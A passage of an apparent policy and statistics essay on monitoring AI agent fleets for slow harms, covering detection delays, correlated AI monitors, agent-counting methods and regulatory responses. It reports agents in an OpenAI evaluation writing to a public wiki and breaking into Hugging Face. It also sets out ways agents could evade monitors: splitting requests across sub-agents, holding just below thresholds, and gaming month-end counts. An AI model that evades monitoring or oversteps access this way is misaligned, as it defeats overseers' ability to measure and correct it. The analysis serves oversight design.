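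The formula also assumes a sudden shift of known size. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022) estimates an unknown size from the most recent readings, and proves that the resulting test is nearly as fast as one designed for the true size when false alarms are very rare. A gradual change takes longer to detect because the first readings contain almost no evidence of it. If an indicator rises by 0.01 standard deviations a month, even a test designed for exactly that trend needs about six years to collect the same evidence, and by then the indicator is only 0.75 standard deviations above its baseline.

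An average delay can also hide the changes that a monitor never detects. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) ran sequential tests on recorded tool-use tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment for agents. One of its monitors flagged 31 of 48 recordings that were each four tasks long, after an average of 2.7 tasks. In a different set of recordings, each eight tasks long, it flagged 17 of 50, after an average of six. Both averages leave out the recordings that ended without an alarm. These shares are weak evidence about years of market data because the recordings were very short, but results for a monitor with a five-year budget should likewise include how many changes it would probably miss in five years.

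### Changes that no sensor picks up

These delays apply only if the readings contain some information about the change. Nagaraj and Lee prove that, in their model, every harmful change is visible at once, visible only through later effects, or invisible to every installed sensor. The distinction depends on two kinds of record. One contains what agents attempt, such as requests and draft orders, before any safeguard blocks them, and the other contains measurements of the resulting conditions.

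A change in what agents attempt is visible at once. For example, if agents begin to request extra processors and the log records the amounts, the next reading contains evidence of the change, even if the data centre refuses the requests.

The monitor can detect other changes only after they affect something it measures. Suppose agents at a port take over the difficult cases, and the staff slowly forget how to handle them. Nobody tests the staff's skills, but the port records how long the backlog lasts after each outage. The loss of skill has to build up before it lengthens the backlog. In the model, an effect with one unmeasured step initially grows with the square of time, whereas a direct effect grows in proportion to time. A tenth of the way through this initial period, the direct effect has reached 10% of its size at the end of the period, and the indirect effect only 1%.

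A well-meaning manager can hide this second sort of change. If the port hires temporary workers after every outage, the backlog doesn't grow, but the permanent staff keep losing their skills. Nagaraj and Lee therefore prefer to detect changes in what agents attempt, which such corrections don't affect.

Third, the change may leave no trace in any reading. Suppose freight companies' agents gradually move from ten underlying models to one, while still reserving the same processors for the same owners. Shared-model exposure rises sharply, but a log that records only amounts and owners looks the same as before. Each reading contains no information about the change, so the formula gives an infinite delay. Collecting more copies of this log would not help, but adding a field for the underlying model would make the change visible.

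Nagaraj and Lee give the example of a coding agent whose monitors count destructive operations but don't record what the operations destroy. If the agent moves from a scratch copy of the software to the main version, the count can stay the same. In their simulation of an invisible change, the monitor's estimate of the probability that something was wrong stayed at its initial 50%, however long the monitor ran. They propose checking the sensors as a set to find the changes that all of them would miss.

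These results rest on strong assumptions. The model describes an agent's risk with two or three numbers that vary normally around a stable level, and treats harmful behaviour as a change in their average. If agents also became more erratic, a monitor could detect that, so the classification may be too pessimistic. The timing of readings must not coincide with a cycle in the behaviour. For example, an office that counted processors every midnight would miss extra ones that agents held only during the day. The harmful behaviour must also last longer than the detection delay, or the monitor will miss it.

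Nagaraj and Lee checked the formula only against their own simulations. The delay changed with the threshold as predicted, to within about 2%, but its length was off by about 14%. All their parameters, including the 0.2 units of information, are illustrative, and nobody has calibrated them to a real fleet. If the true figure were 0.02 units instead of 0.2, the 35 months would become almost 29 years.

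### Five monitors that read the same log

A natural response to a weak signal is to add monitors. This meets the same limit as adding agents. If $N$ monitors measure the same thing, each with noise variance $\sigma^2$, and their errors have correlation $r$, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right),$$

which never falls below $r\sigma^2$. Nagaraj and Lee compare this to a fleet of agents that all run on one underlying model and so share its failures. Five monitors that read the same audit log share every error in it, and one falsified log misleads all five.

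If a single monitor needs 35 readings to detect a change, five monitors with independent errors need about 7 each. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, five monitors need about 21 each, and even a thousand need about 18 each. Shared errors slow detection but don't prevent it, whereas a change that no sensor records can't be detected at all.

Many of these monitors will be AI models that read logs, as in METR's investigation and Anthropic's study of tool calls, so it matters how often different models make the same mistake. The best evidence comes from panels of models that judge other models' answers or label data. A standard formula, $n/(1+(n-1)r)$, converts a panel of $n$ judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

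| Study | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | about 0.21, implied by the last column | 3.5 |

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. The whole panel scored 72.0%, barely above its best member's 71.8%. People also disagree about many of these items, so some shared errors may be reasonable readings,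 but Kohli found that the items' difficulty explained little of the shortfall.

Choosing models from different companies helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of models to check labels for online shopping, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. At a correlation of 0.34, even an unlimited number of families would provide only as much evidence as about three independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not eliminate shared errors. Panels can still be useful, and the one in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members. But a regulator should treat ten AI monitors that all report no change as about three independent opinions.

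Spreading the readings over time doesn't help much either. If three agencies each survey data centres once a quarter, they could all do it in the same month or take turns by month. Taking turns cuts the longest gap without a survey from three months to one, which helps to catch short bursts. But in Nagaraj and Lee, it doesn't change the average time needed to collect enough evidence, because the same number of readings arrives each year. A bias that all three agencies share also appears in every survey, regardless of timing.

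Protecting against false reports can also reduce sensitivity. One monitor that reports a wildly wrong figure can shift the average of all of them by any amount. The median, the middle figure, stays reliable as long as fewer than half of the figures are false. But it uses honest figures less efficiently, and with many independent monitors it lengthens the wait for evidence by about 57%, so 35 readings would become 55.

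Measuring the same activity by different physical or commercial means is the more promising way to reduce shared errors. A data centre's electricity meter, its invoices and a deployer's log can all be wrong, but usually for different reasons. If five monitors chosen this way were equally precise and their errors had a correlation of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the alarm would come after about 10 readings instead of 21, which is almost a year earlier with monthly data.

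## Can a trend be traced to agents when many are uncounted?

Even five well-chosen monitors can show only that an indicator has changed, not that agents changed it. Suppose the price of renting a processor in a region rises by 20% in a year when many companies start to use agents. Agents could be the cause, but so could a chip shortage or a new electricity tax. To estimate how much of the rise agents caused, a monitor has to infer a baseline from companies, places or periods with fewer agents.

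### Comparing early and late adopters

Comparing companies only before and after they adopt agents attributes the effects of everything else that changed in that period to the agents. Difference-in-differences reduces this error by subtracting the change at similar companies that didn't adopt them. Suppose freight companies that adopt agents in January go from renting 100 processors each to 130 by December, while similar companies without agents go from 90 to 105. The estimated effect is (130 − 100) − (105 − 90) = 15 processors per company.

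The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that the adopters would have added 15 processors without adopting, as the other companies did. Nobody can check this directly, so researchers usually check whether the two groups moved in parallel before adoption.

Companies that never adopt agents may be unusual, so late adopters are often a better comparison. A company that adopts in 2028 can be part of the baseline for one that adopts in 2027, until the month it adopts agents itself. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) compared GitHub projects that adopted coding agents with late adopters and projects that never adopted. After agents arrived, code complexity rose by about 35% in projects with no earlier sign of AI tools and about 43% in projects that had already used AI coding assistants.

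In the projects with earlier assistants, however, complexity was already clearly elevated two months before the first recorded contribution by an agent. Either something else was already raising it, or agents were contributing before anyone recorded it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their comparison.

A sound comparison can still mislead if the indicator is a ratio. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, compared 74 Java projects that had adopted coding agents with 77 similar ones that apparently had not. They counted known structural faults, such as parts of a program that depend on each other in a circle. Faults per thousand lines of code fell by 6.7%, but only because agents increased the amount of code by 12.8%. The number of faults hardly changed. Similarly, the share of failed payments could drop just because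 agents split each purchase into ten small ones. A monitor should therefore publish the numerator and denominator separately.

### When few companies are left to compare

Some apparent non-adopters use agents without leaving any trace. Suppose they make up a share $c$ of the comparison group, and agents affect them as much as the visible adopters and at the same time. The comparison group then moves by $c$ times the true effect, and subtracting its change removes part of what the researchers want to measure:

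$$\text{true effect} \approx \frac{\text{observed effect}}{1-c}.$$

Larsen and Moghaddam put $c$ at 8.9% for AI tools in general, which raises their estimate only from 6.7% to 7.4%. The problem grows as agents spread. A true effect of 10% would look like 5% if half the comparison group used agents without being counted, and like 1% if nine tenths did. Detecting a 1% effect would take far more data.

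The few remaining non-adopters may also be unrepresentative. METR (2026) had this problem in an experiment on how much AI speeds up software developers. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR believes this probably made the measured speed-up too small, and calls the result an unreliable signal. A study of dependence would have the same problem, because the people who would lose most without AI are the least likely to volunteer to work without it.

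Comparing adopters with non-adopters also fails when agents affect companies that don't use them. If agents' demand raises the price of a processor by 10% for everyone, the estimated effect on price is zero. The estimate can also be too high. If capacity is fixed and each adopter gains ten processors that a non-adopter loses, the estimated effect is 20 processors per company, although total use hasn't changed. The German petrol study had a usable baseline partly because only about a fifth of stations appeared to have adopted pricing software.

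One remedy is to compare whole regions, so that effects on neighbours count towards the region's total. Agent use seems to vary between regions. Stein estimates that about half of agent tool use is in the United States, 20% in Western Europe and 5% in China, though these figures come from a download registry with mostly Western users. But there are far fewer regions than companies, and regions differ in many ways besides agent use. Price changes in one region can also spread to others that trade with it.

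*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly reported failures blamed on agents, isn't a suitable substitute for a baseline. One research site supplies the largest block of its records, and companies with well-developed disclosure programmes are more visible than others. A doubling in reports could mean that agents are causing more harm or that more people are looking for it.

### Estimating the agents on neither list

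To correct for hidden users, a monitor has to estimate how many agents it is missing. Suppose a payment company identifies 1,000 agents active in a market in March, a group of shops identifies 800 from how they browse, and 200 agents are on both lists. The payment company found 200 of the shops' 800 agents, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all the agents in the market, there must be 4,000. In general, for lists of $n_1$ and $n_2$ agents with $m$ in common,

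$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{1{,}000 \times 800}{200} = 4{,}000.$$

Together, the two lists contain 1,600 different agents, so an estimated 2,400 are on neither. If the formula's assumptions hold, chance would usually throw the estimate off by no more than about 430.

The main assumption, which will often be false, is that being on one list makes an agent neither more nor less likely to be on the other. An agent that imitates a human visitor and types in its user's ordinary card number would be on neither list. If there were 6,000 such agents in addition to the 4,000, the lists would be the same, and the estimate would still be 4,000 when the true number was 10,000. Developers often choose whether an agent imitates people, as they did for six of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, so the same products could be missing from every list.

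The estimate can be too low even if every agent has some chance of appearing. Suppose each list catches 40% of one half of a 10,000-agent population and 10% of the other half. Each list then has 2,500 agents, with 850 on both, and the formula gives about 7,350. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) describes a real case. In 1998, Lawrence and Giles used overlaps between search engines to estimate the size of the web, and warned that their figure was a lower bound. A 2004 reanalysis that allowed for some pages being easier to find gave an estimate about 2.5 times as large.

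Estimates can also be too high. If the shops stopped examining visitors that identify themselves through the payment company's scheme, the overlap might fall from 200 agents to 20. The shops' list would shrink to 620, and the estimate would rise to 31,000. Poor matching also raises the estimate. If the lists use different identifiers and the monitor recognises only half of the 200 shared agents, it will estimate 8,000.

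Two lists aren't enough to test whether they are independent of each other, so *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using three or more. The lists should also come from organisations that work differently. For example, *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* matched official death records with a list compiled from news media. The official records had the right category for only about 45% of the deaths that the researchers could match.

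With good data, such estimates can be fairly accurate. *Evaluating a Targeted Minimum Loss-Based Estimator for Capture-Recapture Analysis* used three lists with 2,584 people to estimate how many San Francisco residents were living with HIV. Its best model gave 13,523, with a 95% interval of 12,222 to 14,824. The true figure, from the city's surveillance office, was 12,507, and most of the other models gave intervals that did not include it. No office has a true figure for agents, but a government could release 100 test agents of its own, including some that imitate people, and count how many appear on each list.

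A monitor with only one list of agents can estimate what share of all agents it covers by comparing the list with later versions. Paris and colleagues did this with 15 collections of German university web pages. Two collections overlap less the further apart they are in time, because pages disappear and new ones replace them. Extending this decline back to a gap of zero gives the overlap between two independent collections made at the same moment, which equals the share of all pages that one collection covers. They estimated coverage of 46%. For agents, overlaps of 32%, 25.6% and 20.5% after one, two and three months would imply coverage of 40%, since each overlap is 80% of the one before and 32% is 80% of 40%. The method assumes that every agent is equally easy to find, so a monitor that keeps finding the same conspicuous agents will overestimate its coverage.

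### Counting agents from the traces they left on a wiki

An incident this year gave outsiders an unusual chance to count agents. In May and June, agents in one of OpenAI's evaluations began writing to a public German wiki for software developers, and OpenAI acknowledged this in September. Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, analysed the wiki's records, which contain 3,103 user names. The agents could choose their names freely, and some used several.

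The test had given each run a fictitious date, and many agents used it in their names. Of the 365 possible dates, 332 appeared, leaving 33 unused. If the dates were random and equally likely, $n$ runs would leave a share of about $(364/365)^n$ unused, which comes to 33 dates when $n$ is 876. So there were roughly 3.5 names for every run. Other methods gave estimates between about 800 and 1,400 runs. If some dates were more likely than others, 876 is too low.

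Establishing who ran the agents was harder. Almost every edit came from a different network address, and over 98% came from addresses registered to Microsoft, whose cloud anyone can rent. Lütje concludes that these addresses could not identify the source.

Detailed logs also did not settle what caused the agents' behaviour. Lütje examined whether newcomers had learned a shared way of marking their reports by reading other agents' pages. Of the newcomers that adopted it, 40% had previously requested pages with such markings, compared with 32% of those that did not adopt it. Lütje first interpreted this as transmission between agents but later withdrew the claim. Agents that chose those pages might have been inclined to write that way anyway, and the logs recorded what agents requested but not what they received or used.

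### Who is in a position to monitor all the agents?

Reid and colleagues, in their August 2026 report from Australia's Gradient Institute, distinguish three deployment settings by how much governance the agents have in common. The last column below is not part of their framework, but follows from who controls the agents:

| Setting | Example | Who could monitor all the agents | How to test what agents cause |
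|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | An insurer's internal claims agents | The insurer | Switch agents off in randomly chosen branches |
| Several organisations share a platform and its rules | Pricing agents in an online marketplace | The platform's operator | Admit agents to different product categories on different dates |
| Open environment with no common authority | Personal agents on the open web | Nobody, by default | Compare regions or periods using partial records |

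In an open environment, no platform mediates between participants. Reid and colleagues conclude that, by default, there is no position from which to monitor the population and no organisation to do it. Participants adopt shared standards voluntarily, so coverage is bound to be incomplete. Organisations could each monitor their own part and combine the results, or estimate the whole from partial records, but Reid and colleagues consider these methods to be at an early stage. Two-list estimates are therefore most needed in open environments, where their assumptions are also hardest to check.

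This gap may not be large in business use yet. Companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 mostly used agents for internal work or for narrow tasks such as answering customers' questions. But a company can enter an open environment without noticing. For example, if a customer sends a personal agent to an insurer's help desk, the insurer no longer governs every agent in the conversation.

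In any of these settings, an effect is easier to trace to a fleet than to one agent. If 100,000 cars together add 700 megawatts to the grid at two in the morning, removing any one of them lowers the total only to 699.993 megawatts. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the law could treat a group of agents somewhat like a company, which is liable as a whole even when no single employee is. A tax or cap on the whole fleet would not require dividing the blame among its agents.

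### Thresholds that agents can learn

The estimates so far assume that agents and their owners don't respond to the monitor. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed threshold, for example by slowing a burst of transactions. If the reporting threshold is 0.01% of a region's computing capacity, a company could hold 0.0099% without filing a report.

Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose metrics that change and that market participants don't know, much as a company doesn't know what a financial auditor will check. Suppose a regulator secretly drew a new threshold at random every quarter, between 0.005% and 0.02%. A company at 0.0099% would exceed the threshold in about one of every three quarters, and would have an almost 80% chance of exceeding it at least once in a year. Keeping a fixed threshold secret would not be enough, because an owner with several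 accounts could hold a different amount in each and see which ones prompted an inquiry.

The objection to secret thresholds is serious. A company can't plan to comply with a limit it doesn't know, or show that the regulator applied it wrongly. Secrecy also makes it easier for a regulator to favour some companies or harass others. Tomašev and colleagues themselves warn that powerful interests could capture the central infrastructure of an agent market, and undisclosed metrics would make such capture harder to notice.

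Tax law offers a reasonable compromise, since the rates are public but the criteria for choosing whom to audit usually aren't. A regulator could publish the duty to report holdings above 0.01%, including those of sub-agents and linked accounts, and keep secret which patterns lead it to inspect a company. An inspection could then lead to a penalty only if the company had broken the published rule. The regulator could also deposit its criteria with a court in advance and publish them two years later, so that companies could check for unfair treatment.

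Changing the metrics makes slow trends harder to measure, because a change in measurement can look like a change in the world. A monitor therefore needs a stable, public set of indicators for trends as well as a changing set for inspections. Owners could try to game the stable set, but a single company would struggle to disguise a region's total electricity load. Such attempts may also leave evidence. If unusually many companies hold between 0.009% and 0.01%, and few hold slightly more, the 0.01% threshold is probably influencing what they hold or report.

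### Do short-horizon agents have a reason to evade?

One might hope that short-horizon agents wouldn't try to game a long-run monitor. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Evasion costs something now, such as the time it takes to split up a request.
2. The monitor's consequences arrive much later.
3. The agent gives later results almost no weight.
4. Nothing else pushes the agent towards evasion.

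Let $k$ be the cost of evasion today, $F$ the penalty, $t$ the number of days until it arrives, and $p$ the amount by which evasion reduces the probability of the penalty. An agent that discounts by $\gamma$ per day gains from evasion only if

$$k < p\,\gamma^t F.$$

Suppose evasion is certain to avoid a €1 million penalty due in one year. With a daily discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, avoiding the penalty is worth far less than a cent today, so even a trivial effort isn't worthwhile. With $\gamma = 0.999$, it is worth about €694,000. The argument that evasion isn't worth the effort therefore applies only to agents with very short horizons.

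The MONA loan experiment gives the argument some support, because only the model with ordinary training learned to get information about nationality past the monitor. But the task had only two steps, so the result is weak evidence about monitors that run for years.

The second premise fails whenever a penalty comes quickly. If a data centre refuses any request for more than 50 processors, even an agent that cares only about finishing today's job has a reason to send two requests for 40, perhaps through separate sub-agents. Unless someone links the sub-agents to their owner, this would distort the records that the long-run monitor uses. Real-time limits can therefore make slow trends harder to measure, even though the agent has no interest in hiding them.

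Owners undermine the fourth premise. A company that discounts next year's money by 5% values a €1 million fine due in a year at about €950,000 today, so it has reason to avoid the fine. It can instruct its agents to avoid identification or spread its purchases over several accounts. The agents' short horizon then hardly matters, because following the instruction is part of today's task. Still, it helps if evasion has to come from owners, because investigators can look for the instructions they write or the settings they change, and the law can punish a company in ways that it can't punish an agent.

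Competition can also produce evasion that nobody intended. Suppose 1% of a fleet happens to split its requests in a way that escapes notice. Inspections lead deployers to replace the other agents, whose number shrinks by 10% a month relative to the unnoticed ones. The unnoticed agents would make up 11% of the fleet after two years and 61% after four. Tomašev and colleagues describe a related pressure, in which agents without safety checks may win business because the checks can make agents slower and more expensive.

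Keeping monitors' scores out of any reward or training signal, as Reid and colleagues recommend, wouldn't stop this kind of selection. To detect it, a regulator could inspect a random sample of companies every year, whether or not an indicator had flagged them. If these inspections found more unreported holdings each year while the number of alarms stayed the same, agents that escape notice would probably be making up a growing share of all agents.

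## Can a warning lead to action in time?

Suppose random inspections do reveal that unreported holdings are growing. The finding helps only if someone can act on it before the holdings are large enough to do serious harm. Nagaraj and Lee express this as a timing condition. Let $E[D]$ be the average detection delay, $\tau$ the reaction time (from the alarm until the response takes effect), $g$ the distance between an indicator's normal level and its limit, and $\nu$ the speed at which a harmful trend closes that distance. Monitoring can be relied on to keep the indicator below its limit only if

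$$E[D] + \tau < \frac{g}{\nu}.$$

Their fast example is the trading agent whose monitor takes 3.5 seconds on average to detect a change. The agent's leverage, roughly the size of its positions relative to its own funds, starts 2 points below the limit and rises by 0.1 points a second, so it reaches the limit in 20 seconds. Slowing the agent down takes another 0.05 seconds, for an average total of 3.55 seconds. If the monitor took a reading every 30 seconds instead of every tenth of a second, detection would take more than 17 minutes.

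Meeting the condition narrowly isn't enough, because leverage also fluctuates at random. Nagaraj and Lee give a formula for the chance that it reaches the limit before the response takes effect. The table applies this formula, assuming that random fluctuations move leverage by about 0.2 points in a typical second:

| Time to detect and react | Chance of reaching the limit first |
|---|---|
| 3.55 seconds | About 1 in 90,000 |
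| 10 seconds | 8% |
| 15 seconds | 33% |
| 20 seconds | 59% |

The 10-second row is probably the realistic one, because a monitor limited to one false alarm a year would need about that long. Interventions may also work only partly, which makes the condition harder to meet.

### A trend that takes years can still outrun the response

Suppose agents do most of a port's scheduling, and staff could take over 80% of the work if the agents stopped. As people leave or lose practice, this share falls by ten percentage points a year. The port decides it can't safely go below 50%, so it has 36 months to act.

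A monitor that takes monthly readings might need 35 months to detect such a change, and retraining staff might take another 12. The total of 47 months would be too late. If the port accepts a false alarm every five years, detection takes 21 months and the total falls to 33, which is just in time.

However, retraining probably takes longer the later it starts, because the experienced people who would do the training are leaving too. If each month of delay adds half a month to the retraining, an alarm after 21 months leads to 22.5 months of retraining, and the port misses its deadline. The latest useful alarm would come after 16 months (16 + 12 + 8 = 36).

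The decline may also start before the agents arrive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. A port's training programme could therefore shrink while the port still hardly uses agents.

The port would do better to measure the skills directly than to use a more sophisticated statistical test. A yearly drill in which staff run the port without agents would disrupt work for a day, but it might show after 12 months that they can handle only 70% of the work. Retraining would then take 18 months and finish six months early.

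Organisations can also lose most of the available time after the alarm. OpenAI's staff had an alert two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but nobody with the authority to stop the test understood what the alert meant. Responses take even longer when they need new rules. Brokers began reporting to the SEC's audit trail ten years after the flash crash that prompted it.

### Events that leave no time to react

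For some events, Nagaraj and Lee prove that monitoring makes no difference. They consider an irreversible event, such as a payment that nobody can recall, which happens in an instant and has a constant probability per unit of time, its hazard $\lambda$. The probability that it happens at least once in a period of length $T$ is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda T}.$$

A hazard of 1% a year gives a 9.5% probability over ten years, however many monitors are watching. Only prevention lowers that probability, by removing the agent's ability to take the action. For example, a trading desk blocks oversized orders before they reach the exchange, and a company can withhold the password for its main database from a coding agent.

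The proof assumes that no intervention during operation can change the hazard. Nagaraj and Lee defend this assumption by pointing out that a monitor can detect an instantaneous event only after it has happened. Their simulations build in the same assumption, so they are not separate evidence for it.

The assumption is reasonable when harm comes without warning, but much less so when there are warning signs. Suppose an agent is harmless until an attacker takes control of it, and then has a 1% chance each day of deleting a company's only copy of its records. If nobody notices for 100 days, the chance of losing the records is 63%. If a monitor detects the takeover and the company shuts the agent down after ten days, the chance is just under 10%. Monitoring prevents most of the risk even though the deletion itself is instantaneous and irreversible.

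Slow accumulation usually violates the assumption too. If 200,000 agents hold 20% of a region's computing capacity, they acquired it through small reservations, any of which someone could have cancelled along the way. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that intervention can work if the interval between the start of an action and the point of no return is long enough to detect and react. The outcome therefore depends on the timing condition, as it does for the trading agent.

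The point of no return may be hard to recognise. The port can replace each worker who retires until the last person who could train a successor has gone. Reversal gradually becomes harder, without any single day that looks like a catastrophe.

Slow accumulation can also create the conditions for a sudden event. Companies might take five years to move most of their agents to one model, and a flaw in that model could then affect all of those agents within a second. A monitor would be too late to stop the first errors, but it could have reported the growing reliance on that model while it was building up.

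People can also delay actions that would otherwise be instantaneous. If a payment service held every cryptocurrency transfer above €10,000 for 24 hours, the sender could cancel a mistaken one. Nagaraj and Lee class such delays as prevention because someone has to build them in beforehand. But they also require monitoring, because a delay is useful only if someone checks the transfer during that time.

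### Five responses and who can impose them

A warning could lead to a cap on agents' total use of a resource, a circuit breaker that pauses activity, a requirement for human approval, a move to more varied models, or the withdrawal of agents. The authority to impose these is scattered:

| Response | Best suited to | Who can impose it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on total use | Slow accumulation | Each data centre or platform, for its own customers |
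| Circuit breaker | Sudden feedback loops | Stock exchanges and some grid operators |
| Human approval | Rare actions with serious consequences | Deployers and principals |
| Model diversity | Shared mistakes | Each company, for its own agents |
| Withdrawal | Flaws too dangerous to leave in use | Deployers, model developers and, for some models, the European Commission |

A cap is the most direct response to accumulation, and it can work even if nobody knows why agents' use is growing. If a region's data centres stopped accepting new reservations from agents at 5% of capacity, agents' total use would stay at that level, apart from agents that nobody had identified. But a cap at one data centre would only move customers to another. A region-wide cap would need an authority that can bind all the data centres, and no regulator in the US or the EU appears to have a general power to do this for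 agents. The authority would also have to decide who gets the permitted 5%, perhaps by auction. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing revenue from AI progressively, which would discourage growth without setting a fixed limit.

Circuit breakers already have a clear legal basis in some markets. US exchanges normally halt share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day. In Germany, grid operators can temporarily reduce newer home car chargers to 4.2 kilowatts if the local grid is about to overload. If 100,000 cars were charging at 7 kilowatts, this would cut their demand from 700 megawatts to 420. A pause does little about a slow trend, because its cause is still there when activity resumes.

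A deployer can easily introduce human approval. Chan and colleagues suggest pausing an agent that uses unusually large amounts of computing or money until the deployer has confirmed that the user approves, much as banks suspend an account after a suspicious payment. Approving small increases one at a time may not limit accumulation, however. A person asked every morning about five more processors will probably say yes each time, but would have to think harder about a quarterly request to raise the company's total from 500 processors to 1,000. The EU's requirement for human oversight covers only high-risk systems and doesn't apply to them until December 2027 at the earliest.

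Operators have to diversify their models before a failure occurs. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the harm from a shared failure is proportional to the share of agents exposed to it, so moving half of the exposed agents to models without the same flaw would halve the harm. Separating agents from each other can help even more when errors spread. If each harmful event in a fleet triggers 0.9 others on average, one initial event leads to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. If the operator splits the fleet into two halves that can't contact each other, each event triggers only 0.45 others and the total falls to about 1.8.

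A company that pays for a second model bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to others in its market. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of cyberattacks, companies invest too little in prevention for this reason, which is an argument for regulation. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks to assess the risk of relying on one technology supplier and to plan how they would leave it, but it sets no maximum share for any AI model.

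Withdrawing a model is the most drastic response, and the one made hardest by users' dependence on the model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and to fine the developer for refusing. But at a port that would need 60 days to replace its agents, switching them off overnight could do more damage than the flaw that prompted the withdrawal. A gradual withdrawal would give the staff time to take over. Chan and colleagues add that whoever stops an agent may also have to find and stop its sub-agents. If people have downloaded the model, nobody can recall it from every private computer.

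Reid and colleagues find that the more outsiders an organisation's agents deal with, the less it can control the risks on its own. Their report identifies who could act on each risk, and finds that for some risks no existing organisation can. This is usual for cumulative effects, because the company that notices a trend often contributes only a small part of it.

### When agents learn from the indicator

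Rewarding agents when a long-run indicator improves would restore the incentive that a short horizon was meant to remove. The same thing can happen without any reward for long-run results. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed this with a game in which a program plays against its own previous choice. In each round it can defect or cooperate, with these rewards:

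| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the present round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A program that maximizes only its present reward should defect every time, although it would earn more over many rounds by cooperating. The researchers gave later rewards a weight of zero, and programs trained in the ordinary way almost always learned to defect.

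The researchers then added a second level of selection. They trained many programs in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. The programs' own learning rule was still completely short-sighted, but with a large population they often ended up cooperating. Programs that happened to cooperate had created better conditions for themselves, so they scored well and were copied.

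The cooperation matters because the designers had meant to remove any incentive to set up later rewards, and selection brought it back. A deployer could also restore this incentive by comparing versions of its agents every quarter and keeping those with the best readings. Suppose a monitor counts reserved processors on the last day of each month. A version that happens to release processors at the end of the month and reserve them again the next morning would appear to use few. The deployer would keep it, and soon most of the fleet would behave that way, without any instance having planned to deceive the monitor.

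Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy they call context swapping, in which they rotated the programs between copies of the environment so that one program's preparations benefited whichever program came next. This reduced cooperation to nearly its original level in most versions of the game. But it did not work well in a simulated news service, where selection had improved the programs' predictions of what users would click and made users' interests change faster and further. Rotating agents between a company's branches might therefore help, but relying on it would be risky.

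These experiments used tiny programs, and the simulated news service assumed that recommendations change people's interests. They show that selection can undo a short horizon, but not how often this happens in commercial agents. Even without the second level of selection, some programs trained with one common learning method learned to cooperate in three of five runs. A deployer can reduce the risk by keeping some indicators out of every decision about which agents to train, keep or promote. If the indicators used for selection improve while the others get worse, the agents are probably just learning to score well.

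### Visibility first, or prevention first?

Chan and colleagues treat visibility as a foundation for governing agents, but say that it is "not by itself sufficient", since the people whom agents harm may lack the power to intervene. The German petrol market supports both claims, because price records revealed the higher margins but the authorities had little legal basis for acting on them. A critic could fairly reply that visibility protects nobody unless someone acts on it, and that spending years improving the records may delay simpler limits. However, a regulator can't enforce a 5% cap without measuring how close agents are to it.

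Nagaraj and Lee put structural prevention first. They think monitoring can't remove the risk of a shared, irreversible failure, so companies and regulators should limit dependence on any one model beforehand. This is convincing for sudden failures. Prevention also doesn't require anyone to trust the monitor, which may be a flawed AI system.

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, answer a similar argument for constraints. They agree that capability limits and isolated environments matter, but object that these work only against failures someone has predicted. This objection is good against a list of forbidden actions but weaker against a cap on total resources, which limits damage even from causes nobody predicted. Prevention also gives up some of the benefits of agents every day, even if the harm would never have occurred, while monitoring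 lets people keep those benefits until there is evidence of trouble. Nagaraj and Lee themselves regard monitoring as decisive for reversible harms, so the disagreement about slow accumulation is smaller than their main result suggests.

Kulveit and colleagues raise the more troubling possibility that the institutions expected to respond will lose influence as the trend develops. People influence economies and governments through their votes and purchases, and also because institutions need their labour. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens productive and reasonably content. If it relied mainly on taxes from AI companies instead, that reason would weaken, as it has in some states that rely on oil revenue. Companies that profit from AI could also use the money to lobby against limits on it.

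The reaction time would grow as the indicator rose. A parliament that could pass a cap within a year when agents handle 5% of an economy might be unable to pass one at all when they handle 60%. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, because every limit sacrifices some value and so gives companies a reason to get around it. Countries that adopted strict limits could also fall behind those that didn't.

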